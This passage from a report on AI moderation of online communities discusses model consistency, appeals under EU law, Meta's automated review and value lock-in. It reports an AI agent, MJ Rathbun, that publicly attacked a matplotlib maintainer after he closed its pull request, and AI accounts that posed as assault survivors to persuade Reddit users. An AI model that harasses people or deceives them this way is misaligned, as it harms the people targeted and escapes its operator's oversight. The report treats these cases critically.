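Models therefore mostly agree when an order leaves them nothing to decide. Under the policy that needs judgement, they declined between none and two-thirds of the challenges, depending on the model. Most forum rules also need judgement. A moderator who writes "no bad-faith arguments" in Rules Hub leaves much of the decision to the model, and the rule may have different effects after Reddit changes models. The researchers had fitted the tested policy to Claude's behaviour, though, so a more neutral wording might have produced less disagreement.

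Some variation is desirable. In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the post and the challenge the same and changed only the community named in the prompt. Claude declined 42.7 percent of challenges when the prompt named Moltbook's AI community and 97.7 percent when it named r/Showerthoughts. The prompt had asked for a response that fitted the community's norms, so a model that ignored the name would have failed at the task. The experiment did not test whether Claude's understanding of each community is accurate.

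None of these experiments involved removing a post. Zhang and colleagues write about agents that moderate, but their models played members deciding whether to answer a critic. Not answering is usually harmless, but a moderator agent that doesn't act may leave a violation in place. Removal decisions could be more stable, because the model has a written rule to apply, or less stable in borderline cases. The earlier tests of how rewording affects Reddit moderation decisions also found some instability, though less in larger models.

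### Explaining a decision that may not repeat

Suppose an agent removes a member's comment from a history forum for being off-topic. The member asks why, and a moderator runs the comment through the agent again, but this time the agent leaves it up. The company may have updated the model in the meantime, someone may have edited the system prompt, or the result may have changed by chance, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The moderator cannot tell which of these happened, and the second result does not show that the first was wrong.

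Asking the agent to explain a removal has the same weakness, because a new version can produce a fluent explanation for a removal it would not have made. Such an explanation would be a poor way for a platform to meet any legal duty to give reasons.

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, how the operator accessed it, the policy in the prompt and the software that turned the model's output into an action. For a removed comment, it would also make sense to keep the rule applied, the parts of the thread that the model received and any reason it gave at the time. With this record, a moderator could at least discover that the comment seemed off-topic because the agent never saw the question it answered.

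Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that defending a decision requires showing that the same agent would make it again on the same content. That standard is too strict, because human moderators also disagree with one another and sometimes with their own past decisions. It is also too lenient, because a keyword filter that removes every comment containing the word "god" will always give the same result, even though many of its removals will be wrong.

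A reason is more useful to a member if people can check it against the comment. For example, an agent might say, "Your comment is about Roman roads and this thread is about medieval ones." That is true or false regardless of what the agent would do next time. If it is false, or the rule doesn't forbid such comments, someone with the authority to restore the comment should do so.

Reproducibility matters more when the complaint is about unequal treatment. A member may accept that a comment broke a rule and still object that the agent left up a nearly identical one. Moderators could investigate by running both comments several times under the original set-up. If the agent removes each about half the time, the different outcomes were probably due to chance, and a person should decide such cases. If a company hosts the model, this test is possible only while the company still offers the version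 the agent used. A forum that runs its own open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely, but the moderators of a subreddit depend on Reddit to tell them which model made the decision and to keep it available.

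## Agents that communities had not admitted

Unlike Moltbook, which exists for agents, most forums exist for people, and their members may find out only afterwards that software has been taking part. For four months, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of a subreddit. In early 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

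### Secret persuasion in r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post replies written by language models to debates in r/changemyview, where members invite challenges to their opinions (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The researchers wanted to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. They reviewed the replies before posting them but did not tell the subreddit's moderators or its 3.8 million members.

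The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some claimed invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Other members had no way to check these claims, and few people would challenge someone who says they survived an assault. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments, but some of that advantage may have come from the invented identities.

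The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, according to Ho (2025). In their message, they admitted that the experiment "broke the community rules against AI-generated comments", as quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They apologised but argued that the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the rules.

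The moderators rejected this defence when they made the experiment public in late April 2025. According to Willison, they replied that there was already extensive research on manipulation by language models, and that "it has not been done before" was no excuse for experimenting on people who had not consented. According to Administrata, they had helped more than a dozen other research teams and considered OpenAI's test on an offline archive of the subreddit acceptable.

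An offline test cannot show whether the person who holds an opinion gives it up. The researchers could still have asked for permission. Members might have agreed in advance to receive some AI replies without being told which ones. That would have kept the comparison fair. Jeremy Foote's team did ask before testing its chatbots on Reddit, and most of the subreddits it approached did not take part. Researchers who ask can lose most of the places they hoped to study, but the communities get to decide whether to join.

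Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media reported that Reddit was making formal legal demands against the researchers. The university had approved the study without giving the members of r/changemyview a say. It warned the principal investigator but stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

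### A rejected change to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review each proposed change, called a pull request, and either merge it or close it. By early 2026, coding agents were helping to produce so many poor proposals that the volunteers struggled to review them. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project therefore required any new contribution to involve a human who understood the change.

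Shambaugh had found a way to speed up one operation in the library. Making the change himself would have taken less time than writing it up, but he left it as a task for beginners to learn how the project works. On 10 February an agent called MJ Rathbun took the task. It ran on OpenClaw, the software behind most agents on Moltbook. Its first attempt replaced all 52 uses of a slow function and failed the project's automatic checks, according to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (2026). A revised version replaced the function only where that was safe, and in the agent's own test it cut the running time by 36 percent.

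Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was "intended for human contributors". The agent searched his past contributions, published a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in the closed thread. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and said he was protecting "his little fiefdom". It also called him a hypocrite, because the project had accepted a 25 percent speedup from him. The agent's log of these events, *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned.

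In the project's thread, Shambaugh called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He wrote that someone who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation. Such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he refrained from imposing one because the situation was new. He held whoever had deployed the agent responsible.

The agent posted an apology but left the attack online and went on submitting changes to other projects. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speedup varied too much between machines to justify the change, so they would not have merged it from a person either.

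### The operator's part

Someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, this person describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often, and then mostly sent it short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

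The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back and not to let anyone "bully or intimidate" it. It also included an instruction not to be "an asshole", and nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit these files themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

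Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the account's activity records, which show that it was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it very likely that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it a short order at any point. Only the agent's full message history could show whether that happened, and no outsider has seen it.

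Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. But it does affect the remedy. Legal liability might deter an operator from ordering an attack, but it would do less to prevent one the operator never imagined. In that case, the operator needed a setting that required approval before the agent published posts about named people.

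### Merit against other norms

The agent invoked a norm that many programmers share, recorded in its log as "Judge code on merit, not contributor identity". Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, but the argument clearly appealed to some people.

Open-source projects have other norms that can outweigh merit in this sense. Maintainers want to train people who will stay, and a task set aside for beginners is wasted on an agent that won't. The maintainers of mypy, another Python tool, let experienced contributors use language models but discourage newcomers from doing so, because they want contributors who understand the code. A participant quotes that policy in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a discussion of whether SciPy should bar first-time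 contributors from writing code with AI. The agent never asked why the task was for humans, and its post presented invented details as fact. Both were faults even if these projects have the balance wrong, as someone might reasonably think.

The post was also a punishment, an attempt to damage a named person's reputation because he had enforced his project's policy. Nobody at matplotlib had given the agent the job of policing maintainers. An angry human contributor wouldn't have that job either, but usually risks some of their own reputation by publishing an attack. The agent's account, MJ Rathbun, was disposable, and its owner was anonymous. By contrast, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up, readers knew whom to blame. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised.

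Members of r/changemyview did not know they were arguing with software, but once they found out, their moderators could complain to the University of Zurich. Everyone in the matplotlib thread knew MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but nobody knew whose it was. A visible bot label would have exposed the Zurich accounts from their first comment, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, who needed to reach someone who could switch the agent off.

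It is unclear how common such attacks are. In November 2026 Matias (2026), who ran the r/science experiment on reminders, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to increase. The more routine burden is the volume of AI submissions. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, as saying that maintainers like him were "just praying" not to be the next target of a flood.

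### Rules that communities write about AI

Some communities have begun to write rules about AI. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits, first in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among subreddits in both collections, the share with a rule about AI more than doubled but reached only 1.2 percent. Of the largest 1 percent of subreddits, 17 percent had one.

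The overall figure is low partly because few subreddits publish any rules. Only about a third of the English-language communities in the later collection did, and about 4 percent of those had a rule on AI. Such rules were most common in communities about art or celebrities and less common in support communities. They mentioned images more often than other kinds of AI content, and the most frequent concerns were quality and authenticity. Some banned AI content outright, some banned certain uses, and others required disclosure.

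These figures predate OpenClaw and Moltbook, and the rules mostly concern what people post, not agents that post on their own. A subreddit without a rule on AI content may still object to it, since many of Reddit's norms are unwritten.

Some communities have since adopted much stricter rules. Wikipedia barred AI-written article text in March 2026. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that in October, r/opensource banned any project that uses AI or was built with AI in mind. Projects must also be at least a year old, with several contributors and an existing community. The subreddit also stopped accepting posts in other languages because its moderators could not tell AI writing from AI translation. This excludes programmers who write good software by hand but need help with English.

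### False accusations at AskHistorians

Moderators who enforce a ban on AI writing have to decide whether a person wrote something, and they can get this wrong. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who helps moderate r/AskHistorians, describes the problem in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). The subreddit is for detailed answers from people who know the subject. An AI answer takes seconds to produce, and early answers collect more votes, so it can rank above an expert's answer that took hours to write. Moderators used to assess only expertise, but now they also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

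Members have also started accusing one another of being bots. Bots do post in r/AskHistorians, but Gilbert writes that the accused are rarely bots and are often people with expertise. One was a famous historian who had taken part for years. Accusations fall disproportionately on people who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities. The moderators remove public accusations, but they too have sometimes banned real people by mistake. They allow some uses of AI and hear appeals, yet Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after being falsely accused.

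As with ClueBot NG, mistakes make up a larger share of removals where violations are rare. Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5 percent of Reddit's content is AI-generated. At that rate, 50 of 1,000 answers would come from AI. If moderators caught 80 percent of those and misjudged 2 percent of the human ones, they would remove 40 AI answers and 19 human ones, so nearly a third of their removals would be mistakes.

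### The case for admitting labelled agents

A total ban gives every operator a reason to hide their agents. If a forum admits labelled agents instead, honest operators have a reason to identify theirs, and moderators can spend more time on the rest. Admitting agents also lets the forum keep useful software. Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors rely on bots every day, and even Shambaugh sees "quite a lot of potential" for agents to improve software, though he thinks they haven't reached it yet. He wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that might read the thread and learn how to contribute.

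Labels do not reduce the time it takes to review an agent's work. A maintainer who receives 50 labelled pull requests in a day still has to read them or close them unread. Labels also do not restore a beginner's task that an agent has already done. Admission therefore works better with conditions, such as a limit on submissions, or the trial period and named operator that Wikipedia requires for its bots. Shambaugh's project already sets a similar condition by requiring a human who understands the code.

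As on Wikipedia, such conditions do little about operators who stay hidden, so a forum still has to look for unlabelled agents and risk making false accusations. But a person who used AI only to tidy up their English could say so without fear of a ban.

### What a label changes

Disclosure seems to weaken some kinds of influence much more than others. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much readers changed their views.

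Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew their partner was a bot.

The two results are compatible. A reader can assess an argument about a policy without caring who wrote it, but cooperation depends on what people expect from a partner and feel they owe one. If so, a label would only slightly weaken a bot that supplies facts. It would weaken a counterspeaker that relies on social disapproval more, and the researchers who gave their counterspeech accounts a human appearance may have been right that it helped. A label would most weaken the Zurich accounts that posed as survivors, because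 nobody would accept a bot's testimony that it had been assaulted. This is a guess, since neither experiment took place in a forum.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A separate provision requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

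The duty did not yet apply when either incident happened, and it might not have covered everything in them. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though it is debatable whether this would protect a team that used general-purpose models on an unsuspecting public. Its duties for those who use AI systems also exclude personal, non-professional activity, which may describe what MJ Rathbun's operator was doing. The company or developer that supplies such an agent may still have to make sure people know it is AI.

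MJ Rathbun had already met that requirement in practice, since its website identified it as an AI agent. But Article 50 does not require an agent to reveal who runs it. Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable, provide a way to trace an agent to its owner, and require platforms to enforce both. A platform could release the owner's name only after a serious complaint, which would protect operators who have good reasons for anonymity. But OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so an agent that publishes on its owner's website might never use a platform that knows the owner's name.

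## Meta's replacement of human reviewers and the right to appeal

Scott Shambaugh could not complain to the owner of MJ Rathbun, because nobody knew who the owner was. People whose posts disappear from Facebook or Instagram know that Meta is responsible, but they may struggle to reach a person there. During 2026, Meta has been using language models to replace many of the people who review posts.

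### The work that Meta gave to software

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. The software would take over repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still evaluate the systems and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The rules stayed the same, and Meta writes them itself, whereas Reddit's Rules Hub applies rules written by volunteers.

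Meta replaced human reviewers faster than its announcement suggested. By June, language models had taken over about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that the models review advertisements as well as posts, that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals.

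Older software was already making many decisions, including the obvious ones, so the requests that reached a person were presumably harder than average. Language models are now taking over some of the work that Meta once thought needed human judgement.

Meta says that in early tests the models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It told the Financial Times that overall its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. Both error figures are relative, so they don't show how many mistakes remain. For example, if reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, a model making 13 percent fewer errors would still get 87 wrong. It is also unclear whether an "error" means removing an acceptable post, leaving up a violation, or either.

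An average can also hide poor results in some languages. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages. But EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inaccurate and inconsistent labels on example posts in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak those languages. A company that tested its model against such labels could report high accuracy even if the model often misunderstood what people meant.

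### Restrictions during two election campaigns

In October 2026, Meta's systems restricted political accounts in the United States and Brazil. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action to encourage early voting. The organisers could not get back into the account for several hours. Meta's vice-president of communications first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a tool based on Claude reading profiles and posts. Meta also said automation had wrongly taken down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

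In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts and that automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

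Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation. But uneven errors do not prove intent, because translation software could confuse "presidiário" (prisoner) with "presidente" without anyone wanting to help Bolsonaro. The internal messages are more troubling for Meta, but they could also describe a fault that staff had noticed and not yet fixed.

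These cases suggest that automated mistakes can do harm before an appeal can correct them. No Kings needed its account that afternoon, and a correction the following week would have been almost useless. The cases are not good evidence that language models judge posts worse than people do, because both of Meta's explanations for the No Kings suspension concern suspicious account activity, and translation is a separate system.

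Wallace reports that some Meta employees have warned that the company is moving too fast with too little oversight. In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, said that relying mainly on crowdsourced and automated systems for oversight during a fast-moving election was "an untested proposition".

Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. In response, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The campaigns had a court to press for this safeguard, which is much better than most users can expect.

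### The safeguards EFF asks for

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when platforms sent many reviewers home, EFF argued that automated moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. York and McSherry (2026) recall that position in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* and concede in their title that it won't be temporary. EFF now asks under what conditions companies should use AI to moderate, since they will use it anyway. It sees a real benefit in sparing people from reviewing horrific material for low pay, although the people who label such material to train the models face a similar problem.

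EFF makes eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. Automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Companies should disclose when they use it and regularly audit it for bias. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context of a post, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. EFF also opposes laws that force platforms to automate, even indirectly. For example, a law that required removal within minutes would leave no time for a person to read the post.

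Meta's plan conflicts with the recommendation not to replace moderators. The two positions are closer on appeals, but in its announcement Meta promises human involvement only when someone appeals a disabled account. Someone who has a single post removed may deal mainly with Meta's AI support assistant, which explains removals, lists the options for appeal and tracks what happens next.

EFF's eight recommendations are about legitimacy, meaning whether users have good reason to accept a decision. Users may still reject the authority of a platform that follows all eight, or be content with one that ignores them. Researchers have run several experiments on perceived legitimacy, which is whether users do accept a platform's authority.

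### Whom people accept as a moderator

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The decisions concerned nine real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers chose nearly all of these posts because people in an earlier survey had disagreed about them especially strongly.

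Each participant saw one decision attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The study randomized whether the post had stayed up or come down. Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 5, including that the decision-maker could be trusted and that Facebook should keep using it. The five ratings add up to a score between 5 and 25.

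The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury. The algorithm scored 0.78 lower than the contractor, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When participants compared all four directly, 51 percent called the algorithm the most impartial, but 34 percent called it the least trustworthy. Many thought that software has no agenda but cannot follow the nuances of language. Some of the algorithm's supporters would trust it only if they could appeal to a person.

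Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked a harder question of 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Participants had to suppose that they disagreed with a decision about whether content was harmfully misleading, and then rate whoever had made it. They saw only descriptions of the decision-makers, with no actual posts. These are some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

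| Decision-maker | Rating |
|---|---|
| 30 people representative of the nation, who passed a knowledge test and discussed the content | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three users of the platform, without a test or discussion | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored only slightly higher than a coin flip, and the head of the social media company scored about as low as the coin flip. Juries of ordinary people matched the experts when they were large enough, had passed a test and could discuss the content. Enlarging the jury from 30 people to 3,000 brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above the best expert panels, while Democrats rated the expert panels higher.

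The gap between experts and the algorithm was 20 percent of the scale in this study and 9 percent in the earlier one. Participants who saw no post may have relied more on the description of the decision-maker because they had little other information. Neither study described a language model that could explain its decision, and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023.

A panel of 30 people cannot discuss every doubtful post on Facebook. Martel and colleagues suggest that panels could instead help set the standards used to train and evaluate software. No one has tested whether the software would then gain some of the panels' popularity.

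### Agreement with the decision

In the 2022 experiment, participants' ratings depended much more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. Pan and colleagues used a five-point scale to measure how closely the decision matched what each participant wanted. Each step towards agreement raised the rating by 1.87 points, slightly more than the difference in ratings between the algorithm and the experts, and moving across the full scale raised it by about 7.4 points. Agreement alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in ratings.

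Part of this effect comes from how the researchers measured legitimacy. One of the five statements was about satisfaction with how the decision-maker had handled the post, which is close to asking whether the participant agreed. But the results were similar when the researchers analysed the five statements separately, so that statement cannot explain the whole effect. Choosing divisive posts may also have made agreement matter more than it would for an advertisement for fake sunglasses. The participants were bystanders, and people whose own posts had been taken down might care even more about the result.

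A survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, also found that agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect on perceived legitimacy. It made little difference whether the decision came from an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society group. Being able to contest a decision did not help much by itself either. Perceived legitimacy was highest when users agreed with an algorithm's decision that was open to challenge, and it dropped significantly when they disagreed with such a decision.

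A platform that offers appeals mainly to make users accept unpopular decisions may therefore be disappointed. But appeals also correct mistakes, and a user whose post is restored benefits regardless of what others think of the process.

If agreement matters so much, software could become popular by making the decisions most users would make. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three sets of decisions on real comments from American news sites. An AI system had sorted the comments into those to publish and those to hold back, and paid professionals had then made the final decisions. Later, 863 registered users said which comments they would remove, without knowing what the AI or the professionals had decided. Ten of the comments were uncivil, with two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

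| | Uncivil comments published | Agreement with users | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66 percent | | |
| AI system | 70 percent | 65 percent | 56 percent |
| Professionals | 50 percent | 54 percent | 50 percent |

The last column gives the agreement expected if each side chose its usual share of comments to publish at random. Much of the AI's agreement with users arises because both left most comments up. The AI and the professionals disagreed on only four of the ten comments, so a different set of ten could have given another result. Most users sided with the AI on three of the four disputed comments, and users were evenly split on the other.

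Barnoy warns that closer agreement with users does not make AI moderation more legitimate. Users chose to leave the doxxing comments up 84 percent of the time. Software that did the same would please most users, but the person whose details were exposed would still have good reason to object. If appeals also followed majority opinion, the process would fail the people who most need it.

### One removed post under European law

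The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires several of these safeguards. It allows software to make the first decision on a post but limits software's role once the user complains.

Suppose a town councillor in Ireland receives a threat on Facebook and posts a screenshot of it, asking whether anyone recognises the sender. A language model treats the threat as her own words, and Facebook removes the post. This is a familiar kind of false positive.

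1. **Statement of reasons.** Facebook must tell the councillor what it has done, which facts it relied on, and which law or rule it thinks she broke. The explanation has to be specific enough for her to challenge it. "You violated our standards" would not be enough.

2. **Disclosure of automation.** The statement must also explain any use of automation in the decision, including whether software detected the post. Facebook does not have to identify the version of the model or reveal its prompt, so the councillor could not check whether the same system would reach the same decision again, a problem that also arose with the agents on Moltbook.

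3. **Internal complaint.** She has at least six months to complain to Facebook, free of charge, and can point out that she was the target of the threat. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and Facebook may not make it solely by automated means. It must give her a reasoned answer and restore the post if her complaint shows that the removal was wrong.

4. **Outside dispute settlement.** If Facebook refuses, she can take the dispute to any suitable independent body that a national regulator has certified. It should normally decide within 90 days, and she pays little or nothing. If she wins, Facebook pays the body's fees. The decision does not bind Facebook, but she can also go to court.

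If a reviewer sees the model's verdict beside the complaint, spends ten seconds on it and clicks "uphold", the appeal arguably wasn't decided "solely" by software, but the councillor has hardly had a second opinion. EFF's recommendation that human moderators decide appeals is stricter, though a reviewer in a hurry can defer to software under either rule. Showing reviewers the post and the complaint before the model's verdict would be a better safeguard.

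These duties also do little for people who need a quick answer. If the councillor's post had been about an election that weekend, a decision within 90 days would have come too late. The law exempts most small companies from the duties on complaints and dispute settlement, but still requires them to give reasons. It did not protect the No Kings organisers at all, and US federal law has no equivalent.

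### Why the share of successful appeals is not an error rate

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A platform that reverses half of the decisions users challenge is not necessarily wrong in half of all its decisions, because the users who choose to appeal are not a random sample.

Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, 500 of them (5 percent) wrongly, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly. On platform A, appealing is easy and few people appeal without a good case. On platform B, the form is confusing, so many wrongly treated users give up, while persistent rule-breakers appeal routinely.

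| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 190 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Total appeals | 390 | 525 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of removals that were mistaken | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Platform B looks far more accurate, but it makes the same number of mistakes and corrects only a quarter as many. A low reversal rate can also mean that whoever hears the appeals repeats the original error. If a second copy of the same model decided the appeals, it might reverse almost nothing. These figures may also leave out violations that the software missed, since someone has to notice and report them first.

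Reversals can also reflect new information. The model that removed the councillor's post may have had only the screenshot, whereas the reviewer also has her explanation. A platform may also restore a post because it has since changed the rule. Reversals are still useful for finding problems. If appeals from Arabic speakers suddenly began to succeed twice as often, for example, someone should investigate.

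To estimate the error rate, a platform could draw a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and have people judge the posts without seeing the original decision. The Digital Services Act comes close to requiring this, since platforms must report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate separately from the figures on complaints. Even with a random sample, the error rate would depend heavily on who judged the posts. In Barnoy's study, users and professional moderators disagreed in 46 percent of decisions about uncivil comments.

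## One model across many communities and the risk of value lock-in

An appeal can restore a post that a model wrongly removed, but it does less to change a standard that the model applies in thousands of forums at once, because each appeal concerns a single decision. If the forums come to depend on the model, that standard may become very hard to change, which is the worry about value lock-in. Researchers disagree about how permanent a standard must be to count as locked in.

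### How permanent lock-in has to be

In the strong sense, lock-in fixes values for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill compares society to hot glass, which people can still shape but which might cool and set (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to his book, describes lock-in as the point when "the values that control actions stop changing". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how AI could bring this about. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it might build AI supporters that do. It might also use AI to make commitments that bind people indefinitely, or to shape future generations' preferences.

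Value lock-in can also mean something milder that is already possible. *ProgressGym* (2024) applies the term to present-day AI systems that entrench society's current biases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) contrasts society-wide lock-in with a local version, in which an AI system keeps one person's preferences unnaturally fixed while they interact with it.

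Some of these milder cases are closer to path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones harder. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" only for choices that make the alternatives practically unattainable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that a technology often becomes entrenched more because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate than because it is better.

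A subreddit that had relied on a model for three years could still return to human moderation, but it would have to recruit and train volunteers and perhaps rebuild its old filters. This is lock-in only in the weak sense that switching back takes work, and nearly all the evidence about forums concerns this kind of lock-in.

### A loop between people and models

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models could cause lock-in through a feedback loop. Developers train models on what people write and prefer. Users hear the same beliefs back from the models and become more confident in them. Developers then train new models on what those users write. At each step, people and models mistake repetition of their own views for independent support.

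The formal model reduces this to a group of people and one AI system estimating an unknown number. Everyone repeatedly takes their own noisy measurements. The people also see the AI's current estimate, and the AI sees theirs, but the people don't talk to one another. Each person weights the AI's reported confidence by λ₂, and the AI weights each person's by λ₁. A weight of 1 means accepting the reported confidence in full, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

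Suppose the AI becomes one unit more confident for no good reason. Each person who reads its estimate becomes λ₂ units more confident. The AI then reads the estimates of all N − 1 people (N counts the AI too) and gains λ₁λ₂ units from each. The original unit has come back as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units, although nobody has measured anything new. If this number is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every round trip. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit returns as 1.21 units, and after ten round trips it has become about 6.7. New measurements add only a constant amount of evidence at each step, so the echo eventually overwhelms them. The group stays fixed on whatever its early measurements happened to suggest.

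Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group will almost certainly never settle on the true value. The proof does not establish how far off the group will be, and the average of many early measurements could be quite close. A large group does not automatically cross the threshold, since people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. The result does show that enough trust and a failure to notice where the information came from can cause lock-in, even without bad intentions or a biased model.

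The more serious danger for a forum may be that members change their minds about what they want, whereas the truth in the equations is fixed. A system that gave more and more weight to its early estimate of what members wanted would keep enforcing those preferences after the members had changed their minds or left.

### Simulated believers and real users

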